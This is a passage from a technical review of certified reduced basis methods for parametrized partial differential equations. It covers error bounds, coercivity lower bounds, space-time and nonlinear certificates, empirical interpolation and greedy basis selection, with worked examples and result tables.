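where $r_{\mathrm{adj}}$ is the residual of the adjoint problem. The product of two small residuals restores the squared effect.

In the wall, the adjoint for the joint temperature is flat in the left layer and falls linearly in the right. Only its height depends on $m$, so one adjoint snapshot reproduces it exactly. At $m=2$ the correction of $-1/6$ changes the estimated joint temperature from 0.667 to exactly 0.5, and the bound becomes zero, although the temperature field is no better. In realistic problems the correction is not usually exact. For the same output accuracy, Rozza and colleagues estimate that using the adjoint cuts the online work by 75% if both reduced models converge exponentially at the same rate, and by more if they converge slowly. However, each additional output needs its own adjoint,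 so the advantage disappears when there are many outputs. The effectivity also has no general upper limit, because the primal and adjoint errors may cancel in the true output error while the bound multiplies their sizes.

### Keeping full-size vectors out of the online stage

A reduced model with 20 unknowns can still be slow, because both its matrix $V^{\mathsf T}A(\mu)V$ and its residual depend on the full-order matrix $A(\mu)$. Early reduced basis codes rebuilt the small matrix from the large one for each new parameter, and Rozza and colleagues attribute the codes' modest speedups partly to this step.

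The way around it is *affine parameter dependence*, the assumption that

$$a(w,v;\mu)=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Theta_q(\mu)\,a_q(w,v),$$

where the functions $\Theta_q$ depend only on the parameter and the terms $a_q$ do not depend on it at all. For the wall, $Q=2$. The two terms are the integrals over the layers, and their coefficients are 1 and $m$.

Offline, the computer solves for $N$ snapshots and projects each of the $Q$ terms onto them, which gives $Q$ small matrices. Online, it sums these matrices with the weights $\Theta_q(\mu)$, which takes on the order of $QN^2$ operations, and solves the resulting $N\times N$ system, which takes on the order of $N^3$.

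The residual norm needs one more idea. By linearity, the Riesz representation is a combination of fixed functions,

$$\hat e(\mu)=C+\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Theta_q(\mu)\,c_n(\mu)\,L_{qn},$$

where $C$ comes from the load and $L_{qn}$ from applying term $q$ to basis function $n$. Computing these functions takes $1+QN$ full-size solves, all with the same matrix, which therefore needs factorising only once. The online stage never uses the functions themselves, because $\|\hat e\|_X^2$ depends only on their inner products with one another. For the wall there are three functions and six distinct inner products, and the whole calculation reduces to

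$$\|r\|^2=2-2c\,(1+m)+c^2(1+m^2).$$

At $m=2$ this is $2-4+2.222=0.222$, as before. When the residual is small, the large terms nearly cancel, which makes the formula sensitive to rounding. In general, the online sum takes on the order of $Q^2N^2$ operations. None of the online operation counts depends on the size of the full-order model.

They do contain $Q$, which can be much larger than the number of parameters, particularly when the geometry varies. Snapshots computed on different shapes cannot be added together, so the method first maps every shape onto a fixed reference shape. If the right layer of the wall had thickness $L$, stretching it to unit thickness would change its coefficient from $m$ to $m/L$ and add no terms. More complicated shapes need many pieces, each with its own mapping. Prud'homme and colleagues needed 44 terms for a truss described by four parameters. The user's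 choice of pieces can also greatly change the number of terms. In an example from Rozza and colleagues, an elastic square with a rectangular hole needed 19 terms with one subdivision and 7 with another. The online work for the error bound grows with $Q^2$, so the better subdivision reduces it by a factor of about seven.

If the coefficients do not separate in this way, an affine sum can approximate them. This introduces another error, which a rigorous certificate must include.

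### A lower bound on the coercivity constant

Computing $\alpha(\mu)$ exactly means finding the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A(\mu)w=\lambda Xw$, where $X$ is the matrix of the norm. Both matrices have the size of the full-order model, so this is impractical in the online stage.

In 2002, Prud'homme and colleagues found their lower bounds mostly by inspection. This worked well for a seven-parameter cooling fin with a central post and four side fins, where the effectivities at one representative parameter value were between about 2.5 and 2.9. The truss was harder because its parts can rotate almost without deforming. These rotations store very little energy, so the available lower bound is tiny and the resulting error bound is very large.

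For the truss they instead compared two reduced models, one with $N$ basis functions and one with $2N$, and took twice the difference between their outputs as the error estimate. The effectivities were close to 2. However, the estimate is a valid bound only if doubling the basis at least halves the error, and nobody can confirm that for a given query without knowing the true output. They describe it as a bound only in the limit of large $N$, so it is an error indicator and not a certificate.

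**The min-theta bound.** A rigorous shortcut exists if every coefficient $\Theta_q(\mu)$ is positive and no term $a_q(w,w)$ is ever negative. Feel++'s *Inf-sup lower bound*, part of the documentation for a finite element library, lists it as the "Min Θ" approach. Compute $\alpha$ once, at a reference parameter $\mu'$. In moving from $\mu'$ to $\mu$, each term of the energy changes by the factor $\Theta_q(\mu)/\Theta_q(\mu')$, so the total falls at most by the smallest of these factors:

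$$\alpha(\mu)\ge\alpha(\mu')\,\min_q\frac{\Theta_q(\mu)}{\Theta_q(\mu')} .$$

For the wall with $\mu'=1$ this gives $\min(1,m)$, which happens to be exact. For the thermal block it gives the smallest conductivity. But the conditions often fail when the geometry varies, and they fail in three of Rozza and colleagues' examples: flow around a submerged body, a cracked plate and an elastic block.

**The successive constraint method.** Huynh, Rozza and colleagues (2007), in *A successive constraint linear optimization method for lower bounds*, introduced a method that also covers these cases. For any function $w$, let $y_q=a_q(w,w)/\|w\|_X^2$. Then

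$$\frac{a(w,w;\mu)}{\|w\|_X^2}=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Theta_q(\mu)\,y_q ,$$

and $\alpha(\mu)$ is the minimum of this sum over the set $Y$ of all lists $(y_1,\dots,y_Q)$ that some $w$ can produce. The sum is linear in $y$, and $Y$ does not depend on $\mu$. The difficulty is that $Y$ has a complicated shape. The method encloses it in a larger region with flat sides. Minimising over a larger region can only give a smaller result, so the answer is guaranteed to be a lower bound.

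Two kinds of constraint define the region. The first is a box given by the smallest and largest possible values of each $y_q$, which take $2Q$ eigenvalue computations offline. The second comes from selected parameter values $\mu'$, where the method computes $\alpha(\mu')$ exactly and adds the constraint $\sum_q\Theta_q(\mu')\,y_q\ge\alpha(\mu')$, which every point of $Y$ satisfies. Online, finding the minimum is a linear program with only $Q$ unknowns.

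In the wall, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the shares of $\|w\|_X^2$ that come from the two layers, so they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The box constraints alone allow both to be zero, which gives a useless lower bound of zero. An eigenvalue computation at $m=1$ adds the constraint $y_1+y_2\ge1$, which raises the minimum of $y_1+m\,y_2$ to $\min(1,m)$.

A matrix whose coefficients change sign shows what the method adds. Take

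$$A(\varphi)=\begin{pmatrix}1.2+\cos\varphi&\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&1.2-\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix},$$

with ordinary vector length as the norm. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.2 for every angle $\varphi$, but the min-theta bound does not apply. The values of $y$ that multiply $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ trace out a circle of radius 1, and the box is the square around it. The corners of the square lie 1.414 from the centre, so at 45° the box gives $1.2-1.414=-0.214$, and a negative number cannot serve as $\alpha_{LB}$. Eigenvalue computations at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° cut off the four corners and leave an octagon. Its corners lie 1.082 from the centre, so the lower bound is now at least 0.118 for every angle.

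To choose where to add constraints, an automatic procedure also computes an upper bound on $\alpha$, finds the parameter in a training sample where the relative gap between the two bounds is largest, and adds a constraint there. Rozza and colleagues stop when the gap is at most 75% of the upper bound. The lower bound is then at least a quarter of $\alpha$ throughout the sample, so its inaccuracy loosens the output bound by at most a factor of four. Between sample points the lower bound is valid but may be much smaller than $\alpha$, or even negative, which leaves that query without a certificate.

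A thermal block with eight parameters needed 12 constraint points, while the flow around a submerged body needed 63 with only three parameters. Rozza and colleagues expect the number of constraint points to grow exponentially with the number of parameters when the min-theta conditions fail. They computed the eigenvalues for the flow problem to a relative accuracy of about 1%. Their iterative solver approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so a strict proof would require subtracting an allowance for this error.

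**Problems without coercivity.** For sound waves at a fixed frequency, $a(w,w;\mu)$ can be zero or negative, and $\alpha$ is no longer any use. The inf-sup constant replaces it:

$$\beta(\mu)=\min_w\max_v\frac{a(w,v;\mu)}{\|w\|_X\|v\|_X}.$$

Setting $w=e$ gives $\beta\|e\|_X\le\|r\|$, so the error bound becomes $\|r\|/\beta_{LB}$. Near a resonance, $\beta$ approaches zero and the bound grows very large. Huynh and colleagues tested their method on an acoustics problem of this kind. The same approach works because $\beta^2$ is also a smallest eigenvalue, but squaring the operator raises the number of terms from $Q$ to as many as $Q(Q+1)/2$, which is 325 for $Q=25$. *A posteriori error estimate for RBM solutions of 2D Maxwell's problem* (2009) calls the lower bound a "bottleneck" of the reduced basis method, especially for such problems.

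Much of the later work tries to reduce this offline effort. Chen and colleagues (2008), in *A monotonic evaluation of lower bounds for inf-sup stability constants*, made the successive constraint method more stable with fewer offline computations, and Huynh, Hesthaven and Patera (2010) found a formulation for inf-sup constants that leads to smaller optimisation problems. Sirković and Kressner (2015), in *Subspace acceleration for large-scale parameter-dependent Hermitian eigenproblems*, added information from a small subspace. According to *Uniform Approximation of Eigenproblems of a Large-Scale Parameter-Dependent Hermitian Matrix* (2024), bounds that combine such a subspace with eigenvalue perturbation theory converge faster than those of the original method. *A Tree-Based Localized Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic PDEs* (2026) still uses the original approach, combining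 the dual norm of the residual with a successive constraint lower bound.

### Measured sharpness and speed

Rozza and colleagues measured effectivities for a thermal block of nine squares, with eight variable conductivities, each ranging from 0.1 to 10. The output was the average temperature along the heated edge. With the min-theta bound, the effectivity is at most 100.

| Snapshots | Largest output bound | Largest effectivity | Average effectivity |
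|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 31 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 37 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 62 | 12.1 |
| 40 | 0.0012 | 73 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 58 | 10.3 |

The largest effectivities come close to the upper limit, but this has little practical effect. Every ten additional snapshots reduce the largest bound by a factor of 11 to 13, so a bound that is ten times too large leads to about ten unnecessary snapshots. For heat carried along a channel by a moving fluid, a problem that needs the adjoint, the largest effectivities were between 47 and 94 and the averages between 6 and 18.

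For a simpler block with one variable conductivity, an a priori theorem guarantees exponential convergence, but its bound is far from sharp. With the conductivity again between 0.1 and 10, the theorem applies only to 27 or more snapshots, and at 27 it guarantees a relative energy error of at most 37%. In the experiment, six snapshots reduced the error to about one part in a million.

The speed test used an elastic cube containing a box-shaped inclusion, with the three dimensions of the inclusion and its relative stiffness as parameters. Rozza and colleagues chose the basis size so that the reduction error was roughly comparable to the finite element model's own discretisation error:

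| Full-order unknowns | Reduced unknowns | Online speed-up, including the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6,315 | 15 | about 50 |
| 26,952 | 22 | about 500 |

The offline stage for the finer model took as long as 54 full solves, so the reduced model saves time overall only after roughly that many queries. The error bound took about 70% of the online time, which is plausible because, with 48 affine terms and 22 basis functions, $Q^2N^2$ is about 1.1 million, compared with about 11,000 for $N^3$. Rozza and colleagues think the factor of 500 is probably too optimistic, because they compared against linear elements and a direct solver, and better finite element methods would have reduced the speedup. Prud'homme and colleagues had reported savings of at least a factor of 10, typically 100 and often 1,000 or more, though for the reduced solution without the error bound.

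Certified outputs are often used in further calculations, which can magnify the error bound. In the cracked plate, the quantity of interest was the energy released as the crack grows. Rozza and colleagues estimated it by computing an output for two crack lengths that differ by 0.01 and dividing the difference between the outputs by 0.01. The two error bounds add up, and the division multiplies their sum by 100. The error bars were too wide to be useful with 15 basis functions but much narrower with 30. An engineer can add basis functions during the online stage until the bound meets the tolerance.

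A reduced model may be unnecessary when there is only one parameter. In the one-parameter block, Rozza and colleagues also tried fitting a polynomial directly to the output at well-chosen parameter values. The polynomial was more accurate than the reduced model and faster to evaluate. But to choose those values well, the user had to know to take the logarithm of the conductivity first, and efficient interpolation is much harder with several parameters. The polynomial also has no residual, so a rigorous and sharp bound on its error is difficult to obtain.

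## 2003 to 2014: bounds for time-dependent and nonlinear problems

The 2008 form of the residual bound applies only to linear, steady and coercive problems. Many simulations don't meet these conditions. For example, a heat shield warms up over minutes, and the equations for moving air are nonlinear. Patera's group published a rigorous bound for a simple nonlinear flow equation in 2003 and one for time-dependent heat conduction in 2005. Much of the later work dealt with cases where the early bounds were far too pessimistic.

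### Adding up residuals over time

A time-dependent full-order model usually advances in steps of length $\Delta t$. With the backward Euler method, the temperature $y_k$ at step $k$ satisfies

$$(y_k-y_{k-1},\,v)+\Delta t\,a(y_k,v;\mu)=\Delta t\,f_k(v)\qquad\text{for every }v,$$

where $(w,v)$ is the integral of $wv$ over the body. Grepl and Patera apply Galerkin projection at every step. If $e_k$ is the error of the reduced model and $r_k$ its residual at step $k$, then

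$$(e_k,v)+\Delta t\,a(e_k,v;\mu)=(e_{k-1},v)+\Delta t\,r_k(v).$$

The new error therefore comes partly from the previous error and partly from the latest residual. To bound it, set $v=e_k$ and write $|e|^2$ for $(e,e)$. The two products on the right satisfy

$$(e_{k-1},e_k)\le\tfrac12|e_{k-1}|^2+\tfrac12|e_k|^2,\qquad r_k(e_k)\le\frac{\|r_k\|^2}{2\alpha_{LB}}+\tfrac12\,a(e_k,e_k;\mu).$$

The second inequality uses coercivity. Substituting both gives

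$$|e_k|^2-|e_{k-1}|^2+\Delta t\,a(e_k,e_k;\mu)\le\frac{\Delta t}{\alpha_{LB}}\|r_k\|^2 .$$

If both models start from the same state, adding these inequalities over $K$ steps cancels all the intermediate terms $|e_k|^2$ and leaves

$$|e_K|^2+\Delta t\sum_{k=1}^{K}a(e_k,e_k;\mu)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta t}{\alpha_{LB}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|r_k\|^2 .$$

The right side of the inequality contains only residual norms and the lower bound on the coercivity constant. Grepl and Patera call the inequality "very classical". Their contribution was to compute the right side online without full-size vectors, by storing inner products as in the steady case.

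The bound never decreases with time, and it grows as the square root of elapsed time when the residual is constant. For the single equation $e'=-e+r$ with $r=0.001$, the bound after 100 time units is 0.01, but the error then is just under 0.001. The *accumulated* error on the left side is also close to 0.01, so the bound is sharp for that quantity but ten times too large for the current error.

Grepl and Patera tested the method on a heat shield with a hot outer face and three channels of cooling air. The two parameters set how easily heat passes through the outer face and the channel walls, and the output is the shield's average temperature. The full-order model had 1,396 unknowns and took 100 time steps.

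| Basis functions | Average effectivity, temperature field | Average effectivity, output | Largest relative output bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.44 | 96 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 31 | 0.0067 |
| 12 | 1.03 | 8.4 | 0.00026 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 17 | 0.0000011 |

The output bound requires an adjoint solution, now computed backward in time from the output time. Because the equation's coefficients do not change with time, one adjoint solution, shifted in time, can be used for all 100 output times. As in the steady case, the output bound does not account for any cancellation between the primal and adjoint errors, so its effectivity is higher. With 20 basis functions, computing the outputs and their bounds took about 1% of the full-order computing time.

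Because the heating schedule in a control problem is unknown when the basis is built, Grepl and Patera take their snapshots from the response to one short pulse of heat. The response to any other schedule is a sum of shifted and scaled pulse responses, so a basis that captures the pulse response well also works for other schedules.

### Real and apparent exponential growth

The heat equation is coercive, so it continually damps old errors. Without coercivity, errors can grow. The equation $e'=Le+r$ shows the difference when the residual $r$ is at most 0.001 and there is no initial error. If $L=-1$, the error always stays below 0.001, but if $L=1$, the best possible bound is $0.001\,(e^{t}-1)$, which is 0.147 at time 5 and 22 at time 10. A better basis helps little, because cutting the residual tenfold delays a given error by only 2.3 time units.

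When $L$ really is 1, a constant residual produces exactly this error, so the bound is not to blame. But the standard derivation, an energy estimate like the one above, often finds growth in systems that have none. Consider

$$e_1'=-e_1+4e_2+r_1,\qquad e_2'=-e_2+r_2 .$$

Without residuals, $e_2$ decays to zero, and then $e_1$ does too. Until then, $e_2$ feeds $e_1$, and the length of the vector $(e_1,e_2)$ grows fastest, at a rate of 1, when the two are equal. An energy estimate uses this maximum rate at every moment, so for a residual of length 0.001 it gives the same bound as $L=1$, which is 22 at time 10.

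The true error never exceeds 0.005, because the effect of a residual is multiplied by at most $e^{-s}(1+4s)$ after time $s$, and this factor integrates to 5 over all $s \ge 0$. The energy estimate is therefore more than 4,000 times too large at time 10, and the ratio keeps growing exponentially.

Similarly, a diverging flow can spread a warm patch over a larger region, which increases the integral of the squared temperature for a while, even if the heat later escapes through cold boundaries.

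### One bound for the whole time interval

*An improved error bound for reduced basis approximation of linear parabolic problems* (Urban and Patera, 2013) avoids assuming the worst case at each time step by treating the solution's whole history as one unknown function of space and time. Urban and Patera had announced the idea in a short note, *A new error bound for reduced basis approximation* (2012).

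We measure the size of a history by the square root of the integral over time of its squared length. For the pair of equations above, the error history is then at most 5 times as large as the residual history, so the stability constant for the whole history is at least 1/5. Both bounds hold however long the time interval is.

For a differential equation on the time interval from 0 to $T$, the space-time form and its inf-sup constant are

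$$b(w,v;\mu)=\int_0^T\big[(\dot w,v)+a(w,v;\mu)\big]\,dt,\qquad \beta(\mu)=\min_w\max_v\frac{b(w,v;\mu)}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The norm of $w$ combines its energy over the interval, the size of its time derivative and its value at the final time, while the norm of $v$ contains only the energy. The rest of the argument is the same as for steady problems without coercivity, and the error is at most $\|r\|/\beta_{LB}$.

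For the heat equation, Urban and Patera prove that $\beta$ is exactly 1 and the error bound equals the error, provided the norm uses the energy at the current parameter. The online stage needs a fixed norm, which makes the bound somewhat looser. With suitable trial and test functions, the space-time equations coincide with the Crank–Nicolson method, a standard time-stepping scheme, so the reduced model can still advance one step at a time.

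Their main test was the equation

$$\dot u-u''+\mu_1\,(x-\tfrac12)\,u'+\mu_2\,u=g$$

on an interval of length 1 with both ends at zero. The $\mu_1$ term describes a flow away from the centre, and the spatial operator loses coercivity when $\mu_1$ exceeds about 20. Even then, with $\mu_2=0$, every disturbance eventually dies out. If $\mu_2$ is below about $-10$, disturbances really do grow. The table gives the computed values of $\beta$:

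| Final time $T$ | Flow, $\mu_1=50$ | Flow, $\mu_1=150$ | Real growth, $\mu_2=-20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.056 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 0.019 | 0.0023 |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.00004 |
| 2.0 | 0.027 | 0.0057 | not computed |

In the flow problems, $\beta$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to $\mu_1T$, so the error bound for a given residual norm grows roughly linearly with time. Urban and Patera estimate that the corresponding constant from an energy estimate is about $10^{-8}$, and using it would make the bound on the order of a million times larger.

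With $\mu_2=-20$, $\beta$ falls by a factor of 7.6 for every 0.2 units of time. This matches the growth rate of the slowest-varying disturbance, $20-\pi^2\approx10.1$. A space-time bound removes only the spurious growth introduced by the energy estimate, so it still grows exponentially when nearby solutions separate exponentially, as they do in chaotic systems.

Urban and Patera observed the linear growth in computations but did not prove it, and they had no theoretical bound on the effectivity for flow problems. Finding $\beta$ means solving an eigenvalue problem with one unknown for every grid point at every time step. This was easy for their one-dimensional test with 19 grid cells, but it requires heavy offline computation for a three-dimensional model.

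The constant is simpler to get when the spatial operator is symmetric and coercive. *A reduced basis method for parabolic PDEs* uses a least squares formulation, whose solution is the history with the smallest residual. The resulting space-time problem is also symmetric and coercive. If the conductivity varies between 0.1 and 10 times its reference value, the coercivity constant is at least 0.1, and this bound requires no space-time eigenvalue computation. The formulation does not cover flow problems like the one above, whose spatial operator is not symmetric.

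### Proving that a nonlinear solution exists

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a viscous fluid, are nonlinear because the fluid carries its own momentum, so the velocity multiplies its own gradient. An approximation to a nonlinear equation can have a small residual even when the equation has no solution nearby, or none at all. For example, $u^2=-0.01$ has no real solution, but the guess $u=0.1$ leaves a residual of only 0.02.

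Veroy and Patera (2005), in *Certified real-time solution of the parametrized steady incompressible Navier–Stokes equations*, therefore start with a test for existence, based on a theory by Brezzi, Rappaz and Raviart. For an equation with a quadratic nonlinearity, the argument takes only a few lines. Let $\hat u$ be the approximation and $e$ the unknown correction that would turn it into a true solution. Then

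$$Je=r-B(e,e),$$

where $r$ is the residual, $J$ is the equation's linearisation at $\hat u$, and $B(e,e)$ is the quadratic part. Suppose that $\|r\|=\varepsilon$, that $J$ has stability constant $\beta$, and that $\|B(w,v)\|\le\kappa\|w\|\,\|v\|$ for all $w$ and $v$.

We can look for $e$ by repeated substitution: insert a trial correction on the right and solve the linear equation for a new one. If the trial correction has length at most $\delta$, the new one has length at most $(\varepsilon+\kappa\delta^2)/\beta$. The iteration cannot leave the ball of radius $\delta$ around $\hat u$ if this is no more than $\delta$, that is, if $\kappa\delta^2-\beta\delta+\varepsilon\le0$. Such a $\delta$ exists when

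$$\tau=\frac{4\kappa\varepsilon}{\beta^2}<1,\qquad\text{and the smallest is}\qquad \delta=\frac{\beta}{2\kappa}\Big(1-\sqrt{1-\tau}\Big).$$

Inside this ball, each substitution also shrinks the distance between any two trial corrections by a factor of at least $\beta/(2\kappa\delta)>1$. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the iteration converges to the only true solution in the ball, so the radius $\delta$ bounds the error. The iteration does not have to be run, because $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ determine both whether the argument applies and the value of $\delta$.

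For equations of the form $u^2=c$, $\beta$ is the slope $2\hat u$ and $\kappa$ is 1:

| Equation | Guess | Residual size | $\beta$ | $\tau$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2=2$ | 1.4 | 0.04 | 2.8 | 0.02 | Solution within 0.01436 (true distance 0.01421) |
| $u^2=2$ | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 7 | Test fails, though a solution lies 0.91 away |
| $u^2=-0.01$ | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | Test fails, and no solution exists |

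A failed test is therefore inconclusive, and the query has no certificate. The usual remedy is to add basis functions until the residual is small enough to pass. When the test passes, $\delta$ is at most twice the linear bound $\varepsilon/\beta$, and it is close to that bound when $\tau$ is small.

The certificate covers only the solution near the approximation. The equation $u^2=2$ also has the solution $-\sqrt2$, and the Navier–Stokes equations can have several steady flows for the same parameters. Passing the test does not prove that a real fluid would settle into the certified flow, since a steady flow can be unstable.

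For the Navier–Stokes equations, $\kappa$ depends on how large the velocity can be, measured in the $L^4$ norm, for a given size of its gradient. Veroy and Patera derived an upper bound for this maximum and a lower bound for $\beta$, and split the calculation of both bounds and the residual norm into offline and online stages. Because the nonlinear term is quadratic, the residual involves products of pairs of basis functions, and computing its norm online takes on the order of $N^4$ operations. For 20 basis functions that is about 160,000 operations, which is still fast, but doubling the number of basis functions multiplies the work by 16. They tested the method on natural convection in a cavity, where temperature differences drive the fluid round a closed box, and reported rapid convergence and good effectivities.

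The test becomes harder to pass as the Reynolds number, which measures the fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity, rises. At high Reynolds numbers, flows become unsteady and turbulent. In a norm based on velocity gradients, $\beta$ is at most about equal to the viscosity. The residual must be below $\beta^2/4\kappa$, so lowering the viscosity by a factor of ten lowers the largest residual that could pass by a factor of 100. Near a parameter value where two steady flows merge or a new one branches off, $\beta$ approaches zero and the largest allowed residual shrinks with its square.

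Nguyen, Rozza and Patera (2009) treat the viscous Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow that is both nonlinear and time-dependent. They add up squared residuals over the time steps, as in the heat shield example, and multiply the sum by a growth factor that is exponential in time. They compute an upper bound on this factor with the successive constraint method, which is more accurate than assuming one pessimistic growth rate. The error bound needs no existence test because the quadratic error term in the energy estimate becomes the integral of $e^2e'$, which is zero when the error vanishes at both ends of the domain.

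Yano, Urban and Patera later combined the space-time bound with the Brezzi–Rappaz–Raviart test for the same equation, and Yano (2013) extended the combination to the Boussinesq equations, which describe flows driven by heat. Urban and Patera report that both gave significantly better error bounds than earlier methods. The test is still harder to pass over a longer time interval $T$. If $\beta$ falls as $1/T$, as in the flow example, the largest residual that can pass falls as $1/T^2$.

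### Empirical interpolation

The fast online stage needs coefficients that separate into parameter and position, and many do not. Klindworth, Grepl and Vossen (2011), in *Certified Reduced Basis Methods for Parametrized Parabolic Partial Differential Equations*, model a welding torch as a heat source

$$g(x;\mu)=e^{-x_1^2/\sigma_1^2}\,e^{-x_2^2/\sigma_2^2}\,e^{-x_3^2/\sigma_3^2},$$

whose widths $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3$ are parameters. No finite sum of separated terms reproduces this function exactly. The empirical interpolation method, which Barrault, Maday, Nguyen and Patera introduced in 2004, finds a sum that comes close:

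$$g(x;\mu)\approx g_M(x;\mu)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\omega_m(\mu)\,\hat g_m(x).$$

It chooses the functions $\hat g_m$ and an equal number of points $x_m$ offline:

1. Find the parameter value in a large sample for which $g$ reaches its greatest size, and the point $x_1$ where it does so. Divide this $g$ by its value at $x_1$ to obtain $\hat g_1$.
2. Approximate $g$ at every sampled parameter value by the combination of existing functions that matches it at the existing points.
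3. Find the parameter value with the largest remaining error, and the point where that error is greatest. This becomes the next point, and the error, divided by its value there, becomes the next function.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest error in the sample is small enough.

For $g(x;\mu)=e^{\mu x}$, with $x$ and $\mu$ both between 0 and 1, the method first chooses $\mu=1$ and $x_1=1$. The single function $e^{x-1}$ leaves an error of up to 0.63, at $\mu=0$ and $x=0$. Adding that parameter value and point reduces the largest error to 0.04. Online, the method evaluates $g$ only at the chosen points and solves a small triangular system for the weights $\omega_m$.

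Let $\delta_M$ be an upper bound on the interpolation error anywhere in the body. For a steady problem with an interpolated heat source, this error adds a term to the certificate:

$$\|e\|_X\le\frac{\|r_M\|+C\,\delta_M}{\alpha_{LB}},$$

where $r_M$ is the residual computed with $g_M$, and $C$ is the dual norm of a uniform source of strength 1. Klindworth and colleagues derive the time-dependent version by adding the extra term at each step. Adding basis functions shrinks only $r_M$, so beyond some basis size the bound stops improving unless $M$ increases as well. The interpolation error also enters the output bound directly, without a second small factor from the adjoint, and $M$ has to be large enough to keep this term from dominating.

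Treating the interpolated problem as the full-order model avoids the extra term, but the certificate then bounds the distance to a simulation with a different heat source from the one the user specified.

The certificate's rigor depends on how $\delta_M$ is computed. The early method measured the interpolation error at one additional point, $x_{M+1}$. This equals the maximum error if adding one more basis function would reproduce $g$ exactly. Otherwise, it can underestimate the maximum error.

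Eftang and colleagues found a rigorous alternative in 2010. Its simplest version computes the interpolation error at finitely many parameter values, chosen so that every permitted $\mu$ lies within a distance $\rho$ of one of them. If $g$ changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit change in $\mu$, the error for any $\mu$ exceeds the largest computed error by at most $(1+\Lambda)\,\sigma\rho$, where the Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$ measures how much interpolation can magnify a change in $g$. The theoretical upper bound on $\Lambda$ is $2^M-1$, but in the welding problem it rose only from 2.3 with 10 terms to 15 with 50. Using higher derivatives of $g$ with respect to the parameters gives a sharper error bound.

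Klindworth and colleagues compared both methods for the welding source, using derivatives up to the fourth order at 1,000 parameter values and a bound on the fifth:

| Terms $M$ | Largest error in test sample | Rigorous bound | One-point estimate divided by true error (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0023 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.000022 | 0.00012 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.0000018 | 0.000030 | 0.63 |

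On average, the one-point estimate was only about half the true error. The rigorous bound takes much more offline computation but adds none online, because the same number covers all parameter values. For the full welding model, with 23,891 grid points and 100 time steps, a reduced model with 60 basis functions and 36 interpolation terms had a largest relative error of 0.27% and a largest bound of 1.2%.

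Nonlinear terms can also slow down a reduced model. If heat production depends exponentially on temperature, for example, the reduced model has to calculate it at every grid point before projecting, which takes as long as in the full-order model. The discrete empirical interpolation method, which Chaturantabut and Sorensen published in 2010, applies empirical interpolation to vectors. Offline, it saves the vector of nonlinear values at many moments of full-order simulations and extracts its $M$ main patterns by singular value decomposition. The largest entry of the first pattern gives the first grid point. The method then fits each further pattern with the earlier ones at the points chosen so far, and takes the location of the largest misfit as the next point. Online, it calculates the nonlinear term only at these $M$ points and finds the combination of patterns that matches the values there.

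The error is at most the distance from the true vector to the nearest combination of patterns, multiplied by an amplification factor. Suppose there are two grid points and one pattern, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so the method samples the second entry. If the true vector lies a distance $d$ from the line through this pattern, the error is $d/0.8=1.25d$. The factor 1.25 depends only on the pattern and the chosen point, so it can be computed offline. Calculating $d$ requires the full vector, which the method avoids computing. Engineers often estimate $d$ from the patterns they discarded, but those patterns come from the saved simulations, so the estimate is not a guaranteed bound for a new query.

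The rigorous bound by Eftang and colleagues is also harder to apply to nonlinear terms, because it requires limits on how fast the interpolated function changes with the parameters, and that function now contains the unknown solution. *A space-time certified reduced basis method for quasilinear parabolic partial differential equations* (Hinze and Korolev, 2020) treats equations in which a coefficient such as the conductivity depends on the solution. It includes the interpolation error in a space-time residual bound, while the reduced model still advances step by step.

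## 2003 to 2019: choosing the basis and the problems it cannot compress

The residual bound can also help to choose the reduced basis. It takes little computation, so the offline stage can evaluate it at thousands of parameter values and run the full-order model only where the bound is largest. Patera's group introduced this greedy algorithm in 2003.

### The greedy algorithm

Rozza and colleagues describe the procedure for steady problems:

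1. Choose a finite training set of parameter values, usually at random, and solve the full-order model at one of them.
2. Solve the reduced model at every training value and compute its error bound.
3. Solve the full-order model at the value with the largest bound, and add that solution to the basis.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest bound in the training set falls below a tolerance.

For the two-layer wall, with the conductivity $m$ of the right layer between 0.1 and 10, the algorithm starts from the snapshot at $m=1$. The output bound is then 13.4 at $m=0.1$ and 1.3 at $m=10$, so the algorithm adds the solution at $m=0.1$. Every other solution is a combination of these two, so all the bounds drop to zero and the algorithm stops.

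For the thermal block with eight variable conductivities, Rozza and colleagues used 5,000 training values. About 40 snapshots brought the bound on the relative energy error down to 1% throughout the training set. This took roughly 200,000 evaluations of the bound but only 40 full solves for snapshots. The main alternative, proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), would require 5,000 full solves here, because it solves the full-order model at every training value before extracting the main patterns by singular value decomposition. On a block with one variable conductivity, POD had a slightly smaller average error than the greedy basis but a slightly larger worst-case error. The greedy algorithm also spaced its snapshots almost evenly in the logarithm of the conductivity, although this spacing was not specified in advance.

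Time-dependent problems need a modified method, because errors carry over from one time step to the next, and adding only the solution at the worst time step often gives a poor basis. Haasdonk and Ohlberger's POD-greedy method (2008) instead finds the parameter value whose solution history the basis approximates worst. It computes that history in full, subtracts the part that the basis already captures, and adds the main patterns of the remainder to the basis.

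### Training values and new queries

When the greedy algorithm stops, the error is below the tolerance at every training value, but not necessarily at the values in between. With eight parameters, 5,000 training points are as sparse as a grid with fewer than three values per parameter. A grid with ten values per parameter would need 100 million points.

The online bound is a separate guarantee, computed anew for each query, so it holds whether or not the training set contained anything similar.

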